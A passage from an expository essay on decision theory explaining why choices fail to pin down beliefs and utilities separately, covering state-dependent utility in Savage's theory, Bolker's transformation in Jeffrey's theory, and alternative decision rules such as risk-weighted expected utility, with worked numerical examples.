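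The top row of the umbrella table gives the walker a credence of 0.6 in rain and utilities of 0, 5 and 10. To change her credence to 0.2 without changing the expected utility of either option, we multiply all her utilities in rain by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and all her utilities in dry weather by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 15 in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, so its expected utility is still 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. Leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 5 in dry weather, so its expected utility is still 0.8 × 5 = 4.

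A fair coin helped to separate the two explanations in the umbrella table, but it cannot separate these two. Whatever the weather, *V* multiplies both results of the toss and the sure alternative by the same factor, so she is indifferent under the new pair whenever she was under the old one. The coin helped earlier only because both explanations gave each outcome a utility that did not depend on the weather.

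Baccelli explains why Savage could not have excluded the alternatives by adding stronger axioms on preferences. Both pairs represent the same preferences, so any axiom those preferences satisfy cannot rule out either pair. With a finite number of states, we could even choose *Q* to make all states equally likely, and do the same for everyone who satisfies the axioms. Every disagreement in their bets would then appear as a difference in what they want rather than in what they believe.

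The condition that *P* and *Q* give zero probability to the same states is also stricter than necessary. The man for whom nothing would matter after his wife's death behaves like a man who is certain that she will survive. In general, *Q* can give positive probability to a state to which *P* gives zero, provided that *V* gives all outcomes the same value in that state. According to Baccelli, an observer can conclude only that a person gives positive credence to any state in which she cares what she gets, and that she is not certain of any state in which she doesn't care.

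### The wife and her sick husband

The error can be very large. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) adapts Aumann's case to a man paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological disease. His wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money more if she could spend it with him, so each extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Whether or not he recovers, twice as much money is worth twice as much to her.

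An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, and the most she will pay for it is $10,000. At that price she gains $90,000 if he remains paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth 1 to her when he is paralysed and 81 when he has recovered, her expected gain is 0.9 × 90,000 × 1 = 81,000 and her expected loss is 0.1 × 10,000 × 81 = 81,000, so she is indifferent to buying it.

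She will pay only a tenth of the payout. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states will instead conclude that she gives her husband a 10% chance of remaining paralysed and a 90% chance of recovering.

Paying her to report the probability accurately produces the same mistake. Economists often use a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. With a fixed sum of $100, an honest report of 10% would earn her $19 if her husband recovered and $99 if he didn't. A report of 90% would reverse the two payments. Since a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, the honest report has an expected utility of 0.1 × 81 × 19 + 0.9 × 99 = 243, while the false one has an expected utility of 819, the highest of any report.

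A cleverer payment scheme would not help. Any scheme is a menu of acts, one for each probability the wife could report. Someone who really gives recovery a 90% probability, and who values a dollar equally in both states, has the same preferences as the wife. They would choose the same report from every menu, so at least one of them would report the wrong probability.

We also can't tell from her bets whether she wants her husband to recover. If we add any constant to her utility for every outcome in which he recovers, the expected utility of every act changes by the same amount, so her ranking of acts stays the same. The state-independent representation assigns $50 the same utility whether or not he recovers. Taken literally, this would mean that she doesn't care about his health.

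In his answer to Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also proposed describing the outcomes more fully, so that the wife would choose between results such as "$50 and my husband has recovered" instead of plain sums of money. This proposal has some merit, because if an outcome includes everything she cares about, it is hard to see how the state could further change its value.

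But the fuller description has the same problem as the bathing suit at the beach, because one of Savage's acts would now give her "$50 and my husband has recovered" in the state where he remains paralysed. Baccelli objects that the proposal requires infinitely many impossible acts of this kind. He also objects that it rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even though Savage treated the third and fourth axioms as substantive conditions that a person's preferences might not meet.

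### Dollars and yen

In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the problem can arise from nothing more than a choice between two currencies, so an observer cannot avoid it just by staying away from illness and death.

Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and these three exchange rates are the states. A woman is indifferent about which rate she bets on, as long as the prize is one dollar. Within each state, she values money in proportion to its amount. An observer who thinks a dollar has the same value to her in every state will conclude that she gives each rate a credence of one-third.

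Another observer pays her in yen. A dollar can be exchanged for 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, so she must be indifferent between 100 yen on the first, 125 yen on the second and 150 yen on the third. If a yen has the same value to her in every state, her credences must satisfy

*Q*(1) × 100 = *Q*(2) × 125 = *Q*(3) × 150.

They are therefore in the ratio 15 : 12 : 10, and they have to add up to 1.

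| State | Prize that is equally good on each state | Credence if the dollar is constant | Credence if the yen is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | $1, or 100 yen | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| $1 = 125 yen | $1, or 125 yen | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| $1 = 150 yen | $1, or 150 yen | 0.333 | 0.270 |

Both observers follow Savage's method correctly. Each finds that she satisfies the axioms for prizes in his own currency, and each derives a state-independent utility function and a unique credence function. Yet they disagree about whether she thinks the first exchange rate is more likely than the third. The rescaling formula converts one observer's answer into the other's. The observer who treats the yen's value as constant must say that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her in the third state as in the first, because it buys 1.5 times as many yen.

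She prefers 110 yen to a dollar in the first state but prefers the dollar in the other two, so an observer who offered prizes in both currencies would find that she violates the third axiom. He could infer that the value of at least one currency to her depends on the state, but he couldn't tell which one. Perhaps the value of both does, because she cares about what they will buy. The observer could use a basket of groceries as the prize instead, but he would again have to assume that it is equally valuable to her in every state.

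Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a smaller version of the example, in which an event has probability one-half if the prizes are in one currency and one-third if they are in the other. He concludes that the probabilities depend on a conventional choice of the unit of account. The currency example is therefore more damaging to Savage's uniqueness claim than the case of the wife. Assuming state-independent utility gives a definite, though wrong, answer about the wife, but it gives two answers in the currency case, and choosing between them requires a further assumption about which currency has constant value.

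### What the bets do determine

In a 1987 paper on a weak system of axioms for rational behaviour, the statistician Herman Rubin drew the general conclusion that utility cannot be separated from the prior, which is a statistician's credence function before the data arrive. Suppose one statistician gives odds of one to four that a drug is dangerous, and another gives odds of one to eight but considers every mistake about a dangerous drug twice as serious as the first does. They will approve and reject the same drugs on the same evidence, because their decisions depend on prior and utility only through the product of the two.

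An act's expected utility is the sum, over the states, of the products *w*(*s*, *x*) = *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*, *x*). These products are not arbitrary, because an observer who sees enough bets can determine them up to a common unit and a separate zero point for each state. Baccelli describes a group of decision theorists who are content to stop there and no longer try to say what the person believes, since the products are enough to predict many aspects of behaviour that matter to economists.

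The failure of uniqueness affects credences more than utilities. Within any non-null state, the factor *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*) multiplies all utilities equally, so it preserves the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Baccelli therefore argues that choices essentially determine a person's desires but leave her beliefs almost entirely open. Multiplying by this factor also preserves the usual measure of her aversion to risk, which depends on how sharply the value of extra money declines as she gets richer.

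The gaps between utilities have different relative sizes in the two rows of the umbrella table, so no rescaling can turn one row into the other. But one person might have the top row's utilities and a credence of 0.6 in rain, while another has a credence of 0.2 and cares six times as much about everything in rain as in dry weather. An observer still couldn't tell them apart.

Whether her desires are then "essentially determined" depends on what one wants to know about them. Her bets show how a second $100 compares with the first if it rains, and how they compare if it doesn't, but not how $100 in rain compares with $100 in dry weather. Baccelli says most decision theorists want only these comparisons within a state when they measure utility, unless they also want to measure belief. But a single utility function over everything that might happen to her requires comparisons between states as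 well, and the wife's bets don't even show whether money would do her more good if her husband recovered.

### People who do not maximise expected utility

The rescaling argument assumes that the person uses the same credences to evaluate every act. Baccelli rejects two views that decision theorists generally held until recently. The first is that the problem is just as bad for people who follow other rules. The second is that bets can reveal beliefs only if the bettor has some influence over the events.

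His main example is maxmin expected utility, a cautious rule for someone who can't settle on a single credence function. She has a set of them and evaluates each act by whichever function gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose one function gives rain 0.4 and dry weather 0.6, and another gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4. She evaluates a bet on rain with the first function and a bet on dry weather with the second.

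To rescale her utilities, we must multiply them by one factor in rain and another in dry weather, and divide the credences by the same factors. The new credences must add up to 1. Factors of 2 and 0.75 turn the first credence function's 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.2 and 0.8, which do. But they turn the second function's 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.3 and about 0.53, which add up to only 0.83. The only factors that work for both functions are 1 and 1, which change nothing. Baccelli proves that the same holds for any finite number of states if the person uses at least as many linearly independent credence functions as there are states, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If she has fewer, her choices may still exclude some alternatives.

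The proof assumes that utility may depend on the state but not on the act a person chooses. Without this assumption, different factors could apply to different acts and the argument would fail. Baccelli later showed that if both credences and utilities may vary with the act, these variations can cancel out, which adds more representations even for people who satisfy Savage's axioms. The credence functions in a maxmin representation also may not reflect belief alone. A person might use a wide range of them because she has little evidence or because she dislikes uncertainty, and Baccelli acknowledges that choices may reveal only a mixture of the two.

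Savage's result implies that making a person's preferences coherent could make her true utilities harder to find. If coherence means obeying his axioms, it would remove the departures from expected utility that might have allowed an observer to identify her beliefs. She would end up with a single credence function, and every rescaling would again fit her preferences.

### State-independence as a convention

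Some decision theorists accept the algebra and see no problem. They regard choosing the state-independent pair as a convenient normalisation, like setting the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, because all equivalent pairs predict the same choices among acts. For example, every equivalent pair correctly predicts that the wife will refuse the insurance if it costs more than $10,000. The economist Edi Karni, who has spent much of his career on this question, also calls state-independence a convention, but he considers that a problem and has looked for ways to do without the assumption.

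Tsakas traces the harmless-convention view to the early aims of the theory. Its founders wanted to predict choices and to give subjective probability a sound definition. The state-independent pair served both purposes, and they didn't need to claim that it described an actual belief. Applied economists later became interested in what people really think, and they adopted the same pair as the correct measure of it. On the original understanding, the 90% figure summarises the bets when combined with a constant value for money, so it isn't a mistake about the wife.

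Someone who regards utilities and credences as only a summary of preferences can consistently hold this position. But the comparison with 0 and 1 is misleading. Changing the zero point and unit of the walker's utility leaves carrying the umbrella exactly halfway between a soaking and free hands, whereas changing from one equivalent pair to another changes the wife's view of her husband's recovery from very unlikely to very likely. A defender of the convention therefore has to accept that, apart from the convention, there is no fact about which view she holds, or at least none that matters to decision theory. Tsakas replies that observers often want a person's opinion for reasons other than predicting her bets, as when they consult an expert.

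Baccelli considers whether simplicity could justify assuming state-independence, and finds this defence weak. Theorists usually appeal to simplicity to keep an assumption that their theory needs but that doesn't quite fit the data. No data about choices among acts could count for or against state-independence, and economists outside the theory of belief manage without it. Those who study insurance, for example, routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

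## When the same propositions carry both probability and value

Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids Savage's impossible acts but determines credences and utilities less exactly. In Jeffrey's theory, states, outcomes and acts are all propositions, and a person has both a credence in each proposition and a view of how desirable its truth would be.

### Ranking pieces of news

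A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the umbrella". Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, explains that a person prefers one proposition to another when they would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is.

Suppose a soaking has a utility of 0 for the walker and a dry walk under her umbrella has a utility of 5. She thinks that if it rains, there is a 70% chance that she will have the umbrella with her. The news that it will rain is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5. In general, let *P*(*A*) be her credence in *A* and *V*(*A*) its desirability. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true,

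*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. The same rule applies to acts. The value of "she takes the umbrella" is the average value of the ways things might go if she takes it, weighted by how likely each is given that she does.

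Savage listed a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely she is to drown. Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that every proposition divides into more specific possibilities in this way, so no proposition has a value guaranteed to be independent of her beliefs.

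Von Neumann and Morgenstern require preferences over every lottery, whatever its chances. To rank all of them, the walker has to imagine a coin toss that decides whether tomorrow is fine or wet, although no coin can do that. In Jeffrey's theory, she only has to rank "tomorrow is fine or wet" using her actual credences. She doesn't need preferences about what would happen if rain were more or less likely than she thinks. This makes the theory more realistic, but an observer can no longer measure her utilities by varying her chance of getting soaked.

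### When preferences reveal relative credence

Bolker's axioms for a person's preferences include completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and averaging. Averaging applies to any two incompatible propositions, *A* and *B*. If the person prefers one to the other, "*A* or *B*" must rank between them. If she ranks them equally, "*A* or *B*" must have the same rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes averaging as a weak version of independence.

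The remaining axiom, impartiality, concerns likelihood. Suppose that *A* and *B* are equally good news, that *C* is better than both, and that no two of the three can be true together. The less likely *A* is, the more likely *C* is given "*A* or *C*", and the better that news is. So if she would rather learn "*A* or *C*" than "*B* or *C*", she must think *A* less likely than *B*, and if she is indifferent, she must think them equally likely. Impartiality requires this test of equal likelihood to give the same result for any *C* that is incompatible with *A* and *B* and either better or worse than both.

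Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome agrees that the explanation is circular, since it relies on the averaging formula that the axioms are supposed to establish, but he notes that Savage's fourth axiom has the same defect. The test also compares only equally desirable propositions, a limitation that matters more for uniqueness.

Bolker proved the main theorems in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied them to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, he recalls that he first studied averaging hoping to prove theorems about the mathematical spaces used in quantum mechanics.

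### Bolker's transformation

Suppose that *P* and *V* represent a person's ranking. Bolker's uniqueness theorem states that another pair represents the same ranking exactly when it has the form

*V*′ = (*aV* + *b*) / (*cV* + *d*) and *P*′ = *P* · (*cV* + *d*),

where the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* meet these conditions:

- *cV* + *d* is positive for every proposition in the ranking. Otherwise, a proposition that she considers possible would have a zero or negative probability.
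- *cV* + *d* = 1 for the certain proposition, such as "it rains or it doesn't". This keeps its probability at 1.
- *ad* − *bc* is positive. The difference *V*′(*A*) − *V*′(*B*) equals (*ad* − *bc*) · [*V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*)] divided by the product of *cV*(*A*) + *d* and *cV*(*B*) + *d*. Both of those are positive, so the better proposition stays better. If *ad* − *bc* were negative, her whole ranking would reverse, and if it were zero, everything would be equally good.

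The averaging rule still holds after the change. Let *w* = *PV* be the product of probability and value. Both *P* and *w* are additive, meaning that the amount for "*A* or *B*" is the sum of the amounts for *A* and *B*. The new probability, *P*′ = *cw* + *dP*, and the new product, *P*′*V*′ = *aw* + *bP*, are linear combinations of *w* and *P*, so they are additive too. Dividing the new product by the new probability therefore gives an average again.

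If *c* is zero, the condition on the certain proposition makes *d* equal to 1. The probabilities stay the same and the utilities change only in unit and zero point, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. All the additional freedom comes from *c*. A positive *c* makes good propositions more probable and bad ones less probable. It multiplies the probabilities of two equally good propositions by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative probability, which is exactly what the impartiality test can detect. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) reports that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

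### Two paths

A traveller must choose between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In the left world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, worth 1, and the right path leads to bandits, worth −1. In the right world, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5. She gives each of the four combinations of world and path a credence of 0.25. Going left is worth (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25, so she goes left.

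Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1. The four values average 0, so *cV* + *d* is 1 for the certain proposition. The lowest value of *cV* + *d* is 0.5, for the bandits, and *ad* − *bc* is 1, so all the conditions hold.

| Path and world | Destination | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world | City | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right path, left world | Bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
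| Left path, right world | Swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Right path, right world | Village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

With the new pair, the left path has a probability of 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625 and is worth (0.375 × 0.667 − 0.1875 × 0.667) / 0.5625 = 0.222. The right path is worth −0.286, so she still goes left.

Her beliefs have changed, though. With the original credences, her choice of path is not evidence about which world she is in. With the new ones, the probability of the left world is 0.667 if she goes left and 0.286 if she goes right, so going left is evidence for the world in which left is best. She is more confident that whichever path she takes will turn out well, but the bandits are now twice as bad. Setting *c* to −0.5 reverses these probabilities, to 0.286 if she goes left and 0.667 if she goes right, and makes the city worth 2.

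Here *c* can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability that she is in the left world, given that she goes left, can be anything between 0 and 0.8 without changing her ranking of news. This assumes that further details, such as the weather in the city, would not change the value of any destination.

### What happens to the spacing of utility

Bolker's transformation also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. In the published version of their paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2022) describe Eve, a researcher waiting to hear whether a journal has rejected her article, asked for a revision or accepted it. In the table, rejection has utility 0 and acceptance has utility 1. The last two rows apply one of their numerical examples to Eve, and the first row is the mirror image of the last.

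| Explanation | Credence: rejection | Credence: revision | Credence: acceptance | Utility of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Even | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

Suppose Eve learns only that the journal has reached a final decision, so the article is either accepted or rejected. This news is worth (1/6) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.25 on the pessimistic explanation, 0.5 on the even one, and 0.75 on the optimistic one. On all three, it is as good as a request for a revision. An observer can discover that Eve is indifferent between the news and a revision request, but not whether she thinks acceptance is three times as likely as rejection or a third as likely.

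Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the equivalent credences lie along a single line from pessimistic to optimistic. As the credences become more optimistic, the utilities become more "content", their term for later improvements adding less relative to earlier ones. Eve's utility gain from revision to acceptance, divided by her gain from rejection to revision and multiplied by her odds of acceptance against rejection, always equals 1. In the optimistic row, for example, this is (0.25/0.75) × 3. The utility of revision can be anywhere between that of rejection and that of acceptance, as long as her credences keep this product at 1.

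One suggestion in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online comparison of Savage's theory with Jeffrey and Bolker's, is that this non-uniqueness is a built-in form of imprecise probability. That reasonably describes the range of credences, but an observer can't choose a credence and a utility separately. If Eve combined the optimistic credences with the even utilities, news of a final decision would be worth 0.75 and news of a revision 0.5, so she would no longer be indifferent.

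### Propositions as arrows

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with its probability *P* on the horizontal axis and *PV*, its probability times its desirability, on the vertical axis. The city is the arrow to (0.25, 0.25), and the swamp is the arrow to (0.25, −0.125). Placing these two arrows end to end gives (0.5, 0.125), the arrow for "she goes left". A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so a steeper upward arrow represents better news. The slope for "she goes left" is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25.

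Choosing another equivalent pair means applying a linear map to the plane. Linear maps, such as stretches, rotations and shears, preserve the addition of arrows. The map must not reflect the plane, since that would reverse the order of the slopes. Every arrow must also still point to the right afterwards, since probabilities are positive. In the two-path example, the map adds half of each arrow's height to its horizontal coordinate. The city's arrow moves from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.375, 0.25), and the bandits' from (0.25, −0.25) to (0.125, −0.25).

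The graph needs only two dimensions because of impartiality. Bolker reports that a ranking may need more if it satisfies averaging and some continuity conditions but not impartiality. He challenges decision theorists to find an interesting example in three dimensions.

Credence and the product of credence and value can even exchange places, so that a number combining belief and desire in one representation measures belief alone in another. Adding 0.5 to each utility in Eve's even row changes only the zero point and gives utilities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each with a probability of 1/3. The products are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which are the credences in her optimistic row. The corresponding utilities are −1/*V*, or −2, −1 and −2/3, which put revision three-quarters of the way from rejection to acceptance.

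Requiring probabilities to be positive usually leaves more than one possible direction for the probability axis. All the arrows must lie on one side of a line through the origin, and probability is measured at right angles to that line, but usually more than one line will do. The traveller's arrows all lie within 45 degrees of the horizontal, so the vertical line can tilt by almost 45 degrees in either direction before it touches one of them, and each position gives a different direction for probability.

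### How the range of values limits the freedom

The freedom shrinks if some propositions are much better or worse than the rest. Suppose the traveller also considers extreme possibilities, with values as high as 10 and as low as −10, which leave the average value of each of the four combinations unchanged. For *cV* + 1 to be positive at both extremes, *c* must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability that she is in the left world, given that she goes left, is then between 0.46 and 0.54 instead of between 0 and 0.8. If the extremes are 1,000 and −1,000, it is between 0.4996 and 0.5004. These limits are the same however unlikely she thinks the extremes are, provided she considers them possible.

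If her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be zero. Any positive *c* would make *cV* + *d* negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative *c* would do the same for a sufficiently good one. On the graph, some arrows point arbitrarily close to straight up and others arbitrarily close to straight down, so the line cannot tilt. Her credences are therefore unique, and her utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation.

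Her values must be unbounded both above and below to rule out a nonzero *c*. If they had a lower limit but no upper one, a small positive *c* would still be possible, and it would turn *V* into a bounded function. Broome concludes that unboundedness in one direction need not imply extreme desirability. He also says that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains clearly what is special about the preferences of someone whose values are unbounded in both directions. Broome calls the condition Jeffrey stated "intuitively opaque".

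Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons against unbounded preferences, and he cites the St. Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a gamble with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, whose chances are one-half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Broome replies that someone can construct this gamble only by assigning chances to prizes at will, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't permit. His reply allows unbounded values, but a person's credences in more and more extreme propositions must still fall quickly enough to keep every sum finite, because the averaging axiom excludes infinite totals.

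It would be odd if a person's beliefs were more definite when her desires were stronger. Joyce considers the view that a rational person holds only those opinions that her preferences force on her. On this view, someone with moderate desires could not form an opinion about which of two very unequal prospects is more likely, although she could if she cared more. His counterexample is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but can still think some events unlikely.

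### Compared with state-dependent utility

If a person cares what she gets in each of a thousand states, and her utility can depend on the state, then her preferences among Savage's acts leave an observer 999 numbers to choose, whereas Bolker's transformation leaves one, however many propositions there are.

The reason is the denominator in the averaging rule. Each of Savage's acts covers every state, so the states' probabilities add up to 1 and only the products of probability and utility affect the ranking. Jeffrey's propositions have different probabilities, and dividing by them makes the credences affect the ranking separately from the products.

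In the traveller's case, an observer could raise her credence in the left world from 0.5 to 0.8 and keep all four products of probability and value the same. The city and the bandits would each have a probability of 0.4, with values of 0.625 and −0.625. The swamp and the village would each have a probability of 0.1, with values of −1.25 and 1.25. Going left would still be worth 0.25 and going right −0.25, so her choice of path would not reveal the change. But she would now rather learn that she will reach the village than the city, whereas before she preferred the city.

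The wife's ranking of news can also reveal what her bets could not. If she would rather learn that her husband has recovered than that he hasn't, an observer who knows this can tell that she wants him to recover.

Jeffrey's theory determines less than Savage's in another respect. Rescaling Savage's utilities preserves the relative spacing between outcomes within a state, whereas Bolker's transformation can change Eve's utility for a revision from 0.25 to 0.75. In their 2019 version, Samet and Schmeidler show that an observer can identify a single pair of probability and utility, up to the choice of unit and zero, if the observer has Eve's rankings of news under a large set of different acts and those rankings are consistent with one another. This requires the comparisons across hypothetical acts that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

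Evidence about news is also harder to collect than evidence about bets, since nobody can offer Eve a choice between acceptance and revision. Samet and Schmeidler suggest relying on people's reports and checking them with physical measurements. They cite work in which electrical brain signals, recorded while people merely looked at products, predicted which ones they later chose. Many economists accept only choices as evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

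### Objections to the two-path case

The traveller might object that her choice of path can't tell her which world she is in. If we require the probability of the left world to be the same whichever path she takes, *c* must be zero and only the original pair remains. But this requirement is about her beliefs, and it doesn't follow from her ranking of news. Savage's theory builds in a similar requirement, because his axioms are plausible only if states are independent of acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, anyone who sets up the problem this way already assumes some knowledge of the beliefs the theory is supposed to reveal.

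She also assigns probabilities to her own choices before she has made them. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. These probabilities do not affect her decision here. If she were 90% sure she would go left, the city and the swamp would each have a probability of 0.45, and going left would still be worth 0.25.

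A sceptic could object that the construction only relabels a ranking. We write the ranking as a ratio, call the denominator "probability", and then find that other ratios give the same ranking. On this view, the result shows nothing about belief, because nothing in the ranking made the denominator a degree of belief. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that belief and desire are inseparable in general. One can define credence by conditions on belief alone, before utility enters, and Joyce adds a separate ranking of how confident the person is in each proposition. But the criticism does not help an observer who knows only the person's preferences, because the observer has no other basis for deciding which denominator to call the person's credence.

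The completeness axiom is a more serious obstacle to applying the theory to people. It requires a person to have a preference between any two propositions, including propositions that nobody would ever compare and that she cannot control. But the comparisons may be easier than those in other theories. Most people can say whether they would rather hear that they got a job or that a friend is coming to visit, whereas few could rank complete descriptions of two possible worlds. Jeffrey's theory does not need a utility function over such descriptions, because *V* applies directly to propositions.

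The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory, made by causal decision theorists, is that it confuses evidence with causes. Broome describes a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will act as you do. In Jeffrey's theory, the news that you will act nicely is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that you will act nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your act doesn't influence your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily. Joyce agrees that the theory fails as a guide to action but keeps it as an account of rational desire. Broome similarly defends it as a theory of how good things are, since learning that you will act nicely would be good news.

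This dispute affects which pairs of probabilities and values are equivalent. Suppose that the left path is worth 1 in the left world and −0.8 in the right world, that the right path is worth −0.1 in both, and that all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. Going left is then worth 0.1 and going right −0.1. Bolker's transformation with *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 1 leaves the ranking of news unchanged. But a causal decision theorist with the new pair would ignore what her choice reveals about which world she is in and give the left world its overall probability of 0.68. Going left would then be worth −0.33 and going right −0.11, so she would go right. With the original pair, she would go left. Her choice of path can therefore distinguish two pairs that produce the same ranking of news.

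## Changing the rule that combines probability and utility

Jeffrey and his causal critics can recommend different choices to the traveller even when they use the same credences and utilities, because they combine them by different formulas. An observer who sees only her choices therefore has to infer her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires.

### Credences that are not probabilities

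In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the preferences of someone who maximises expected utility also fit credences that are not probabilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent paper that builds on his example, multiplies each of her probabilities by 9 and adds 1. An impossible event then has a credence of 1 instead of 0, and a certain event 10 instead of 1. To fit the same preferences, the rule has to change too. For each event, we multiply the utility of the outcome by the new credence and subtract the utility from the product, then add up the results.

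The walker's credence of 0.6 in rain becomes 6.4, and her 0.4 in dry weather becomes 4.6. These add up to 11, but her credence that it either rains or doesn't is 10, so her new credences don't obey the laws of probability. Leaving the umbrella is worth (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36, and taking it is worth (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45. These are nine times the original values of 4 and 5. The same is true of every act, because the subtraction cancels the 1 that we added to each credence, so her ranking stays the same.

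Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, use a stranger scale, replacing each probability *p* with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which runs from −1 for an impossible event to infinity for a certain one. Any new scale works if it keeps events in the same order of likelihood and the rule for combining it with utility undoes the change.

Preferences that satisfy the axioms therefore don't show that a person's credences are probabilities. Zynda suggested that only what all these scales share is real, which is just the order of likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. Someone who can stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or a certain politician being an alien will choose at once, but will hesitate over which of two politicians to bet is an alien. The natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is much larger in the first case, but an order doesn't represent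 how large differences are.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* avoids this by comparing credence with length. If we lay two sticks end to end, we add their lengths in metres to get the total. If we instead recorded 10 to the power of each length, we would multiply. Nobody would conclude from this that lengths can only be ranked. Similarly, 0.6 and 6.4 can be two ways of writing the same degree of confidence.

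This view of Zynda's example seems right, and it means that the example gives little reason to doubt that a person has one true utility function. The walker's utilities are still 0, 5 and 10, and we can translate every new credence back into the old one. We have only changed the numbers and the formula together, as we did earlier when we replaced *u* with *u*². A change of rule gives more reason for doubt when the rule describes something about the person, such as her attitude to risk.

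### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally, but won't risk a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is very large. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. Expected utility can represent this preference only by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which is accurate for the first drinker but not for the other.

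Money raises a similar difficulty. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The curve in her utility that explains her caution about the small bet implies absurd caution about larger ones, so her caution about the small bet may have another explanation.

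In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that represents this attitude by a separate risk function, *r*. Order a gamble's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. The value of the gamble is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

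The person starts from the worst outcome, since she will get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to her chance of getting at least that much. The risk function never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*P*) = *P* for every *P*, the formula reduces to expected utility. If *r* is convex (curves upwards), she gives proportionally less weight to benefits she is less likely to get.

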